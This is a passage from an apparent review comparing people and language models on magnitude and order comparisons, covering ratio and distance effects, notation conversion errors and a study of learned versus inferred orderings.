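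Models show ratio effects mostly on harder questions, which involve different units, notations or wordings. Cacioli, for example, used phrases such as "three dozen". People show the effect even with single digits, which need no conversion. The models' errors could arise during conversion, and they would be most common for close pairs because a small conversion error can reverse the answer.

The models in the mixed-notation study also did worse with longer numbers. The researchers created the same number of pairs for each length, and both numbers in a pair had the same number of digits, so the ratios between them should have been similar at every length. Weber's law therefore predicts no decline in performance. Longer numbers are harder to convert between notations, which is a simpler explanation than a number line whose noise grows with magnitude.

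The wording of the question affects both people and models. Sasaki and colleagues found that models were usually more accurate when asked for the larger quantity than for the smaller one. They did not test whether this gap is wider for large quantities, as it is when people compare digits.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, compared people and models more directly, using orderings instead of numbers. Forty people learned the order of seven items from feedback on their answers, and were then more accurate on pairs that were further apart. When they had to work out an unfamiliar order from statements in front of them, such as "A is above B" and "B is above C", they were less accurate on pairs that were further apart, because these took more steps.

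Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal, doing better on distant pairs for familiar orders, such as countries by population, and worse on distant pairs for new orders described in the prompt. Russin and colleagues attribute the first pattern to noisy stored ranks, much like positions on a number line. But the seven items that people learned had an order and no sizes, so a distance effect in people or models can come from a learned order without any sense of quantity.
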